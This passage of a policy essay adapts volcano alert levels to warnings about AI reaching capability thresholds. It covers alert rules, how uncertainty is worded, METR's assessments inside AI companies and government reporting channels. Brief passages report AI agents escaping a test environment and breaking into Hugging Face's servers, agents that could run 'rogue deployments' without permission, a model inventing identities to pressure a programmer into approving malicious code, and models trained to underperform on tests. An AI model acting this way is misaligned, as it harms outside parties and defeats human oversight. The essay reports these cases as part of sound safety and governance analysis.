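Once work on the safeguard begins, the evaluator should count only the preparation time that remains. Suppose progress is slow. If the developer waits five months to start, 11.7 months will be left for a safeguard that still needs 12, and the alert will rise to Level 4. Starting at once would leave only seven months of work by then and keep the alert at Level 3.

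Each safeguard needs its own level. In the example, a safeguard that takes three months would still be at Level 1, because the fast estimate of 8.6 months is more than twice as long. A developer could reasonably start the slower safeguard immediately and leave this one for later.

The scheme is fairly robust to measurement error. If the true horizon could be anywhere from 14 to 74 hours, the fast estimate falls to 4.2 months and the slow one rises to 25 months. The alert stays at Level 3, which is reasonable because the safeguard may or may not be late.

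But this also means an evaluator with poor measurements could stay at Level 3 for a long time, as Campi Flegrei has stayed at yellow. Evaluators should therefore publish both estimates with the level, so readers can see whether they are getting closer to the preparation time.

The preparation time is the easiest number to manipulate. If the developer in the example claimed that it could finish the safeguard in eight months instead of 12, the alert would drop to Level 2. That would be fair if the developer had found a quicker method, so someone outside the company needs to check the claim. Setting the boundary between Levels 1 and 2 at twice the preparation time is also arbitrary, and for a safeguard that takes five years it would require forecasting AI progress ten years ahead.

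### Moving up and down

Volcano observatories differ in how much evidence they require before raising an alert level. According to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The art (and science) of assigning volcano alerts levels* (2015), scientists raised Mauna Loa's alert level to advisory after many months of extra earthquakes and ground movement. GeoNet, New Zealand's monitoring programme, raised Whakaari to Level 2 after measuring three times as much sulphur dioxide on a single flight on 26 June as in May 2019.

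An AI evaluator should usually follow New Zealand's example and raise the level as soon as one assessment meets the rule, because further checking would leave less time to prepare. New Zealand's scientists normally meet every week, and any member can call an extra meeting after a significant change. An evaluator might assess the trend every three months and whenever a developer finishes a much stronger model, even if the developer doesn't plan to release it.

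The evaluator also needs a rule for tests that stop working. GeoNet's *What is happening at Whakaari/White Island* (2022) explains that the agency raised the volcano's alert level to 2 because its instruments on the island were failing. Scientists had no evidence that the volcano had become more active, but they could no longer rule it out.

If an AI evaluator's tests saturate, the evaluator could take the last fast estimate and subtract the months since it was made. An estimate of 15 months would fall below a 12-month preparation time after just over three months, raising the alert from Level 2 to Level 3. The developer would then have a reason to pay for better tests. Level 4 is a stronger claim, so the evaluator should raise the alert to Level 4 only on new evidence.

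The level should fall more slowly than it rises. After a later, minor eruption at Whakaari, GeoNet lowered the level within hours because the activity had stopped. That makes sense for a scale that describes current activity, but on a scale meant to guide preparation, such a quick drop could lead a developer to stop work that it would soon have to restart.

AI progress also has lulls that mean very little. The best model's score stays flat between releases, even while the next model is in training. A stand-down rule for the illustrative scheme could have three conditions:

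- The evaluator lowers the alert by only one level at a time.
- Two assessments in a row, at least three months apart, must meet the rule for the lower level.
- At least one of the two must include a new leading model, so that a gap between models doesn't count as a slowdown.

Suppose the next assessment in the example puts the fast estimate at 13 months. That figure alone would lower the alert to Level 2, but the stand-down rule keeps it at Level 3 until a second assessment agrees. Waiting makes the developer more cautious than necessary for a few months if the slowdown is real, but avoids a damaging interruption if it isn't.

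The rule needs an exception for when a safeguard is finished and works. Nothing is left to prepare, so the evaluator can end that alert at once and start again with the next threshold. Level 5 should end only this way, because a model that has crossed a threshold doesn't lose the ability later. For other reductions, the evaluator could copy the USGS practice of giving a level a different meaning when it follows a higher one, and say that the alert has come down but the trend still needs close watching.

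### Where the comparison with volcanoes breaks down

AI developers can react to an alert level, unlike a volcano. A company that wants to avoid Level 4 might give the evaluator a weaker version of its best model, or train the model to do badly on the tests that determine the level. If an alert reveals that a company is close to an important ability, a rival might work faster. An evaluator therefore needs to consider how an announcement could change the trend it describes.

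Reactions to an alert also make the scheme harder to judge afterwards. If an evaluator declares Level 4 and the developer slows down in response, the threshold may not be crossed for years, and the alert would look like a false alarm even though it had worked. Evaluators should record the pace of development they assumed and any later decision that changed it, so critics can tell a bad forecast from a successful warning.

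Researchers could judge Alaska's volcano alerts against 53 eruptions. AI evaluators have no comparable record, but they can test their estimates of the time left before the threshold is reached by checking predictions of smaller steps. In the example, the horizon should double from 32 to 64 hours in 3.6 to seven months. If it takes two months or ten, the evaluator's range was wrong. A series of such checks would show whether the evaluator extends trends accurately, but not whether the threshold is in the right place.

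An eruption is also easy to recognise, whereas evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and there may be no visible sign when it does. Declaring Level 5 will often take as much judgement as declaring the levels below it. The lower levels therefore matter more, because a developer that waits for an unmistakable event may never see one.

Unlike a volcano observatory, a developer can also slow the trend it monitors if its safeguard would be late. In the example, lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to about five, which slows the pace by roughly 30%, would give the safeguard its full 12 months. That would work only if the companies close behind slowed down too, since any of them could otherwise cross the threshold first.

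## Wording the warning

Once an evaluator sets an alert level, someone has to explain it, usually in a short notice called a bulletin. Readers can misunderstand a bulletin even when every word is accurate. At Pinatubo, many people took "possible within 2 weeks" to mean that an eruption was certain in that time. Researchers have tested several of the phrases these warnings rely on, mostly in forecasts of eruptions and epidemics.

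### How people misread METR's chart

METR's chart of time horizons is probably the best-known picture of the AI trend. ErnestScribbler quotes a description of it as "the most important chart in the world", and MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). METR measured only programming and AI research tasks, not jobs lost or the chance of an AI takeover. Yet optimists cited the chart to argue that machines would soon do most of what a skilled person can, people worried about safety cited it as evidence of coming disaster, and chief executives changed their strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments.

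Thomas Kwa, who helped to create the measure, listed common misreadings of it in a note for METR (2026). A model with a five-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for five hours. A company also can't safely hand it every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The horizon also varies with the type of task. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, and Kwa put one Claude model's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes.

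People also treated the horizons as more exact than they were. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought the long-run pace mattered more than any single model's horizon.

The term "time horizon" probably adds to the confusion, since it sounds like how long a model can keep working. An evaluator writing for the public could instead describe "software tasks that take a skilled person about 32 hours". The evaluator could also write that the model succeeds "about half the time" instead of "at 50%", so that readers don't mistake the success rate for the probability of crossing the threshold.

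Words can be as unclear as numbers if readers don't know the standard behind them. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings clearly improved, but METR's staff had also judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Readers would need to know what the bar was to understand how both findings fit together.

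### What "likely" means to different readers

In 2007 and 2008, New Zealand rehearsed its response to an imaginary eruption in Auckland. One practice bulletin described an eruption as "likely" within two to three days if magma kept rising at the same rate. The warning was conditional, like the one at Pinatubo, but officials still had to guess what probability "likely" meant.

*The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* (Doyle, Johnston and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 179 people, about half of them scientists and most of the others emergency managers or officials. Participants moved a slider to show what probability they thought each of seven phrases conveyed. The study compared their answers with definitions from the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

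| Phrase | IPCC definition | Participants whose best estimate fit the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | Below 1% | 7% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 64% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 71% |
| Medium likelihood | 33–66% | 87% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 64% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 31% |
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | 5% |

People's readings differed most from the definitions at the extremes, partly because those ranges are so narrow. Doyle and colleagues acknowledge that the slider may have made very high and very low answers awkward to give. But more than a third of participants placed even "likely" outside its 24-point range. In an earlier experiment by Brun and Teigen, the average reading of "likely" was 67%, but one person could easily mean 51% and another 83%.

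People also read the same phrase differently depending on the outcome it describes. They treat a "slight chance" of cancer as more probable than a "slight chance" of a sprained ankle. An evaluator who writes that a catastrophe is "possible" therefore can't know whether readers will take that to mean one chance in a thousand or an even chance.

The choice between words and numbers can change what people do. In *Uncertainty and decision making*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether they would evacuate an imaginary town after an eruption forecast. Fewer chose to evacuate when the forecast gave the probability in words rather than numbers.

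Numbers can also cause confusion. At the volcano observatory on Montserrat, in the Caribbean, researchers found that probabilities made communication harder because scientists had not explained them well. After the Auckland exercise, some participants regarded a 50% chance as low, while others thought it called for immediate action. Because people can interpret the same probability so differently, the advice in the 2011 survey to give words and numbers together seems right. The alert level can supply the words, as long as its definition appears beside it.

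### When people expect the event

Forecasts usually give a period as well as a probability, and people may not think the danger is equal throughout that period. In another part of the 2011 survey, Doyle and colleagues told participants there was a 68 to 88% chance of an explosive eruption "in the next 10 years" or "within the next 10 years", then asked them to rate the chance of an eruption in particular years.

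The forecast gave no reason to think year 10 was more dangerous than year 1. Most people gave both years the same rating, but among those who read "in", 23 rated year 10 higher and 6 rated it lower. Among those who read "within", 16 rated it higher and 8 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. "Within" therefore looked like a simple way to stop people from placing the danger later.

Using "within" made no difference for periods of less than a week, the kind that matter most in an emergency. Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2014) found in *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions* that both scientists and non-scientists still mistakenly thought the event less likely today than at the end of the period.

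In the 2011 results, readers also made an error in the opposite direction. If the danger is constant, a 68 to 88% chance over ten years is only about 11 to 19% in any one year. Yet 65% of the people who read "within" rated an eruption in the first year as "likely" or higher. Many of them probably applied the ten-year figure to a single year.

An evaluator can guard against both errors by giving a separate figure for the near future. For example, another bulletin from the Auckland exercise gave a 25 to 50% chance of an eruption within 24 hours and a 75 to 90% chance within 48 hours.

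For AI, it may be reasonable to expect the event late in the period. If the best model is well short of the threshold, models are more likely to cross it in ten months than tomorrow. But a developer who reads "a 60% chance within 12 months" may think the problem can wait until next year, even though a safeguard that takes 12 months has to be started now. So the bulletin should give the date for starting work separately from the date when the danger is expected.

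### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Evaluators might leave out the uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people to test whether that fear is justified (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In one study, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some of them saw only that number, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and some also saw a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperature. Across the three topics, trust in the number scored an average of 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop for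 the range was small enough to be due to chance.

Across all four experiments combined, the range slightly reduced trust in the number, but the vague sentence reduced it more than three times as much. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that the number was uncertain.

The team then ran an experiment on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw different versions of a real article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the headline figure of 3.9% recognised that the figure was uncertain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same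 result for Covid-19 statistics, based on 10,519 people.

Some people react badly to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research on environmental health risks, reports that 25 to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An accurate warning seems worth that drawback. AI risk is a divisive subject, as immigration is, so it is also encouraging that when van der Bles and colleagues used immigration figures, people's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

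These experiments mostly concerned uncertain facts about the present, such as the number of people out of work. They are better evidence about how to report a model's current ability than about how to report a forecast.

Readers also pay little attention to how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, people did not see the number as significantly more or less certain. Similarly, a reader might notice that an estimate of "8.6 to 16.7 months" is uncertain without realizing that a 12-month safeguard could be late or early, so an evaluator should say this explicitly.

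### Growth that people underestimate

Steady doubling is hard to picture. People tend to expect a quantity to grow by the same amount each period, even when they know it is growing by the same proportion.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested four ways of presenting the same epidemic to 459 students in Switzerland, none of them studying science or mathematics. In the scenario, a country had 974 cases, and the number grew by 26% a day, doubling every three days. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million. The researchers asked them not to use calculators.

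| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

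Giving students the doubling time helped, and asking them about time helped even more. A month is a natural guess, so the last two groups may have looked more accurate than they were. But when the disease spread more slowly and the correct answer was 80 days, the median answer was 80 days for students given the doubling time and 90 for those given the growth rate.

The students also understood the benefit of slowing the disease much better when it was expressed as time gained. Measures that lengthened the doubling time to eight days would have prevented about 985,000 cases in the first month, but even students given doubling times had a median estimate of 82,000. When the equivalent group was asked how much time the measures would gain, the median answer was the correct 50 days. An evaluator explaining why a developer might slow down should therefore express the benefit in months gained.

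Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tried to correct Americans' underestimates of the virus's growth in March 2020. Participants who guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days underestimated the growth by about 46% on average. Their guesses for the first three days were too high, so they did not simply think the outbreak was small.

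In a later experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Some gave only a final answer, while others first estimated the number at four points along the way. Those who worked in steps gave final answers nearly three times as high and were more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown. In a separate experiment, a brief explanation that growth was speeding up also corrected people's guesses, but only partly. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports a similar effect from short educational messages in Germany.

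Earlier studies had found this bias very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suspect that people paid more attention because the virus threatened them and was constantly in the news. An AI threshold a year away is less vivid, so the same techniques may work less well. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about the bias still made the mistake.

Showing the steps can mislead readers, because a list of dates looks like a timetable and AI progress could slow before the later ones. Each date needs a stated condition and a slower case beside it.

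People can underestimate exponential growth even when they see it on a chart. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a study of exponential growth in graphs, notes that the public and government officials underestimated the spread of Covid-19 even though the media often graphed it. The choice of scale matters because each scale hides something different. On a linear scale, horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours appear as a nearly flat line that suddenly shoots up, even if the doubling time never changed. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes up the same height, so the horizons form a straight line, which makes it harder to see that each increase in hours is twice the last.

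The logarithmic chart is better for spotting an acceleration, because the line bends upwards only when doublings come faster. But someone who overlooks the scale could mistake the straight line for slow, steady growth. As Nguyen and Fithian found, equal steps on METR's chart also don't always represent equal gains in ability. A public bulletin can avoid most of these problems by leaving out the chart and listing a few dates. If it includes a chart, the evaluator should mark the threshold and the date when each projected line would cross it.

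### Two bulletins from the same facts

Suppose an evaluator has to report on the earlier invented example on 1 December 2026. The alert is at Level 3 of five, with 8.6 to 16.7 months left, and the 12-month safeguard is a security upgrade. A weak bulletin might read:

> Our latest assessment found that no model has crossed the capability threshold. AI progress remains rapid, and a future model may reach the threshold. Our estimates are somewhat uncertain. We will continue monitoring.

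Every sentence in this warning is true, but a developer could read it and reasonably do nothing. A better warning also needs a probability. In this example, a model will cross the threshold within 12 months if the doubling time averages about five months or less. If the evaluator puts the chance of progress that fast at 60%, the chance of a crossing within the year is also 60%. That figure is invented too, and a real one would be a judgement, so it needs a range. An evaluator who couldn't defend even a wide range should give only the dates for fast and slow progress, which would still be far more useful than "possible".

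> Level 3 of 5: a safeguard started now may be late.
>
> No model has crossed the threshold. The best one succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 32 hours. The threshold is 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. We tested software tasks that a computer can check. Models do worse at work that calls for judgement.
>
> The length of task that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. It used to double every seven months.
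>
> If the faster pace continues, models will reach 64 hours in March, 128 hours in July and the threshold in August 2027. If progress returns to the slower pace, they will reach it in April 2028.
>
> The security upgrade takes 12 months. We think there is about a 60% chance (range 40% to 80%) that a model will cross the threshold by 1 December 2027, before an upgrade started today would be ready. The chance that one will cross before our next bulletin is below 5%.
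>
> Developers should start the upgrade this month. This level does not call for a pause in training.
>
> If work has not begun by late April, we expect to move to Level 4 even if progress is slow. We will return to Level 2 if two assessments in a row, at least three months apart, show enough time for the upgrade even at the faster pace. At least one must include a new leading model.
>
> We will publish the next bulletin on 1 March 2027, or sooner if a developer finishes a much stronger model.

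The table gives the reason for each change.

| Part of the bulletin | What changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | The level, the distance to the threshold and the type of task now accompany "no model has crossed" | People drew conclusions from METR's chart about work that METR had not tested, and "not crossed" can reassure people as the official remarks did at L'Aquila |
| Direction and speed | Two doubling times replace "rapid" | Schonger and Sele found that fewer people underestimated growth when they knew the doubling time |
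| Condition | "If the faster pace continues" comes before a series of dates, with a slower case after it | Lammers and colleagues found that working in steps helped people grasp the growth; readers at Pinatubo overlooked the condition |
| Probability and period | "About a 60% chance" replaces "possible", and a range replaces "some uncertainty" | People disagree about what words such as "likely" mean, and van der Bles and colleagues found that a vague caveat cost more trust than a range |
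| What to do now | The starting date is separate from the date of the danger | Doyle and colleagues found that people expect the event towards the end of the period |
| What would change the level | Rules for moving up and down replace "continue to monitor" | Readers can check the evaluator's next decision; this rests on practice at volcanoes, not an experiment |
| Next bulletin | A fixed date | Forecasts expire, and a reader needs to know when this one will be out of date |

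The bulletin gives calendar dates because "8.6 months left" is wrong for anyone who reads it a few weeks later. It rounds them to the month to avoid suggesting that the evaluator knows the date to within a few days.

The better bulletin is several times as long as the weak one, and many people will see only the line that a journalist or colleague passes on. It therefore opens with what the level means rather than with "no model has crossed the threshold", the sentence most likely to mislead when quoted alone.

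Researchers tested these phrases separately and on other topics, so the whole bulletin could still confuse people. The evaluator can easily check this by showing a draft to a dozen people who didn't help write it, including some who would have to act on it. They should be able to answer three questions without rereading it: whether a model has crossed the threshold, when one might, and what a developer should do this month. If several of them answer that the danger begins in August and nothing needs to happen before then, the evaluator should rewrite the bulletin before publishing.

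## Who issues the warning and who acts on it

At Pinatubo, one institute set the alert levels, and civil and military officials knew it was their job to evacuate people. For AI, a developer, an independent evaluator or a government institute could each issue a warning, and nobody has settled which of them should. It is also unclear who would have to act on the warning.

### Three possible issuers

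| Issuer | Access to evidence | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete for its own models, poor for its rivals' | Weak, because a warning could slow its own work | Can change its own plans at once, but nobody else's |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever each developer agrees to show | Stronger, but it needs developers to let it back in | Can publish, but can't order anything |
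| Government institute | Depends on the law, and otherwise on developers' consent | Independent of developers, but not of politicians | Can advise the officials who give orders |

The developer usually knows first because it tests models months before outsiders see them. But the public version of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring about the speed-up than the private version. A government institute has no product to sell, but it could still choose its message before its experts have met, as a government department did at L'Aquila.

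The commission that studied the L'Aquila earthquake wanted scientists to estimate the danger and officials to decide what to do about it. For AI, the law could require developers to hand over their measurements, an independent evaluator could set the alert level, and the government could decide in advance what each level requires. At present, independent evaluators mostly depend on invitations from developers.

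An evaluator that works inside several companies can also tell whether a trend is general, which no single developer can. METR's November assessment of Anthropic used about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, so assessing four companies every quarter would take only about ten full-time staff. They would need rare skills, however, and haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups already feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development.

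### How METR works inside AI companies

METR first tried a joint assessment in February and March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and explained how its staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and designed the assessment so that METR could repeat it at intervals instead of waiting for a model release.

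METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet make one hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. METR could warn of this trend without waiting for any model to cross a threshold.

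METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. METR depends on good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor very relevant. Any company could also leave the pilot without the public finding out.

That last concession would do the most damage in a regular warning system. If the company with the worst results can quietly withdraw, readers will see only the better results and may think the whole industry is safe. An evaluator could prevent this by naming the participants at the start.

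In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported the idea. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff got company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to tools as Anthropic's own risk team.

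METR had published its own approach to these assessments the day before. The approach allows METR to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depends heavily on what was removed. The terms of the assessments had varied a good deal over the year.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Leave silently, or redact its own non-public information; it could not veto the joint report | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
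| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, published 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | Redact non-public information and decline requests for data | That Anthropic had redacted evidence, and how much this mattered |

The middle row shows why the terms of a review matter even when a company behaves well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic used neither power and that the reviewers' conclusions did not change. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, perhaps nobody outside would have known it existed.

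### What METR saw in the autumn

For the November assessment, Anthropic offered METR data on both stages of training, the computing power each used, and the benchmark scores of internal models. METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company and its forecasts for a future model. Brinsa points out the value of knowing when most employees could first use each model. With that date, METR could put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

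The access had limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

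METR takes no payment from the companies, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic's own test of independence requires an evaluator to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the condition on shares, but avoiding dependence is harder for any evaluator because this kind of work requires access, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

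### What a reader can conclude from a redacted report

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the strongest evidence, including the forecasts, the analysis of bottlenecks and estimates of how fast algorithms were improving. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Readers can't check the missing evidence, so they have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that progress has doubled, and expects METR to report a doubling 80% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. The report should raise that person's estimate to 80%. Someone who starts at the same 50% but trusts METR less, and puts those figures at 60% and 40%, should raise their estimate to only 60%.

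The redacted pages do not necessarily contain proof. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team as well. Mowshowitz may still be right in thinking that METR was implying it had a stronger case than it could publish.

Anthropic would want to keep its training methods from rivals anyway, so the redactions alone aren't a sign of hidden danger. Even without the redacted evidence, the published benchmark scores support the claim that progress has sped up. Readers have much less evidence about how much of the change came from AI or whether it will continue, and a warning depends on the latter.

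A second evaluator could help by examining the same private data and publishing only whether it agreed. Mowshowitz prefers the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full report without the company's rivals seeing it.

### The dispute over publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues, giving a personal view rather than METR's, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. The aim is that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions.

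Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. The field first needs much more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing that evidence would let companies learn from one another's safety work, which they struggle to do privately for social and legal reasons, and would bring in scientists who have less to gain from faster AI development. It would also expose weak evaluators, since a company could otherwise hire a friendly one and publish only its verdict.

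Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. It redacted the November assessment to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a serious reason to redact a report about acceleration, because publishing a better training method could speed up the trend the report warns about.

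Cotra's argument seems strongest for evidence about safeguards. If one company finds a better way to monitor its models, everyone benefits when others copy it. Evidence about pace, however, could show a rival how to go faster. But the evaluator can say how much a company is speeding up, or give a range of dates for what it expects next, without revealing the company's methods.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR explained its methods in its August report on an incident at OpenAI but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as METR could, whereas no reader of the November assessment could interpret it that well.

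### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also learn from employees, who may notice things that nobody thought to include in the data. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how uncertain that channel can be.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August.

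On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it didn't describe what they had done. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

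Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

That could happen even if OpenAI was right. An employee who doesn't know what counts as a breach will probably tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. Before any interviews, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing on which subjects staff may discuss and whom they can ask when unsure. Without such an agreement, the law may not protect staff who talk to an evaluator. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney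 general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators.

### Whether warnings are a form of advertising

Some people dismiss developers' warnings as marketing, because calling a product dangerously capable also tells customers that it is very capable. The timing of the November assessment makes this objection more plausible, because Anthropic was about to sell shares in what Chan and Huamani said could be the biggest initial public offering ever. Investors might well be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

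Anthropic's behaviour in August is hard to reconcile with the idea that it exaggerates for publicity. It could have told the public that the speed-up was roughly twofold, but METR found that the public report understated the acceleration. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, which would be a large sacrifice to make for publicity.

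The objection is a better reason for outside checks than for ignoring warnings. A company can profit from a true warning, but it can also choose which facts outsiders confirm. Anthropic went ahead with the study of its pace but dropped the check on how much computing power went to safety, and nobody outside the company knows whether the result would have been unfavorable. A measurement deserves more weight when an unpaid evaluator chose the question than a company's general statement that its next model may be dangerous.

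### Who would receive the warning

A volcano observatory warns a civil defence agency that already has evacuation plans. California probably has the closest arrangement for AI. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They report other serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which succeeded the agency that earthquake scientists advised during the 2009 swarm.

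Developers must also send that office, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries could include a warning about a trend, but the office would still need people who could interpret it and a plan for responding.

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compared national approaches. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models with developers' agreement, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates disaster response. Companies have promised in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators.

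By September, after the summer's security incidents, Congress was considering stronger measures. Semafor reported growing agreement on a bipartisan Senate bill. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency and certification of new models, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three state laws, called AI agents' hacking and cheating "a warning shot to us all". The incidents persuaded people whom measurements alone had not, as visible explosions did at Pinatubo.

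The European Union's AI Office receives developers' full safety frameworks, including their forecasts of when they will reach the next risk tier. Under the voluntary code, developers have two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate models and restrict their sale. It also allows a panel of independent scientists to send the AI Office a formal alert. The alert has to concern a particular model, so a finding that models in general are improving faster might not qualify.

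The British government already has one body that could issue the warning and another that could act on it. Its AI Security Institute tests models, and in one test, according to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The Cabinet Office maintains the national risk register and coordinates the response to major emergencies. But the government set up the institute to do research and give advice, so the two bodies would need to agree in advance on what the Cabinet Office does when the institute reports that progress has sped up.

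China has gone further in making AI part of ordinary emergency planning. Its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and its emergency law already includes a phase for monitoring and early warning. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped.

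METR, an evaluator, has ways to reach several of these governments. It lists a partnership with the British institute, technical assistance to the European AI Office, and membership of a Californian task force on cybersecurity. The larger gap is in what governments have agreed to do with a warning. The reporting deadlines in California and the EU, and New York's 72-hour deadline, start when something goes wrong, not when progress accelerates.

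### Preparations and who would order them

In its 2025 advice to the US government, METR recommended preparing several measures that officials could introduce later if needed. Developers above a certain size would report their training runs and submit their safety plans to outside oversight, and those with sufficiently capable models would need stronger security. METR also wanted the government to measure how far AI had automated AI research, which would give officials a trend to watch.

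The table lists preparations that an accelerating trend could justify. Where there is no recent example to go by, the times are rough guesses.

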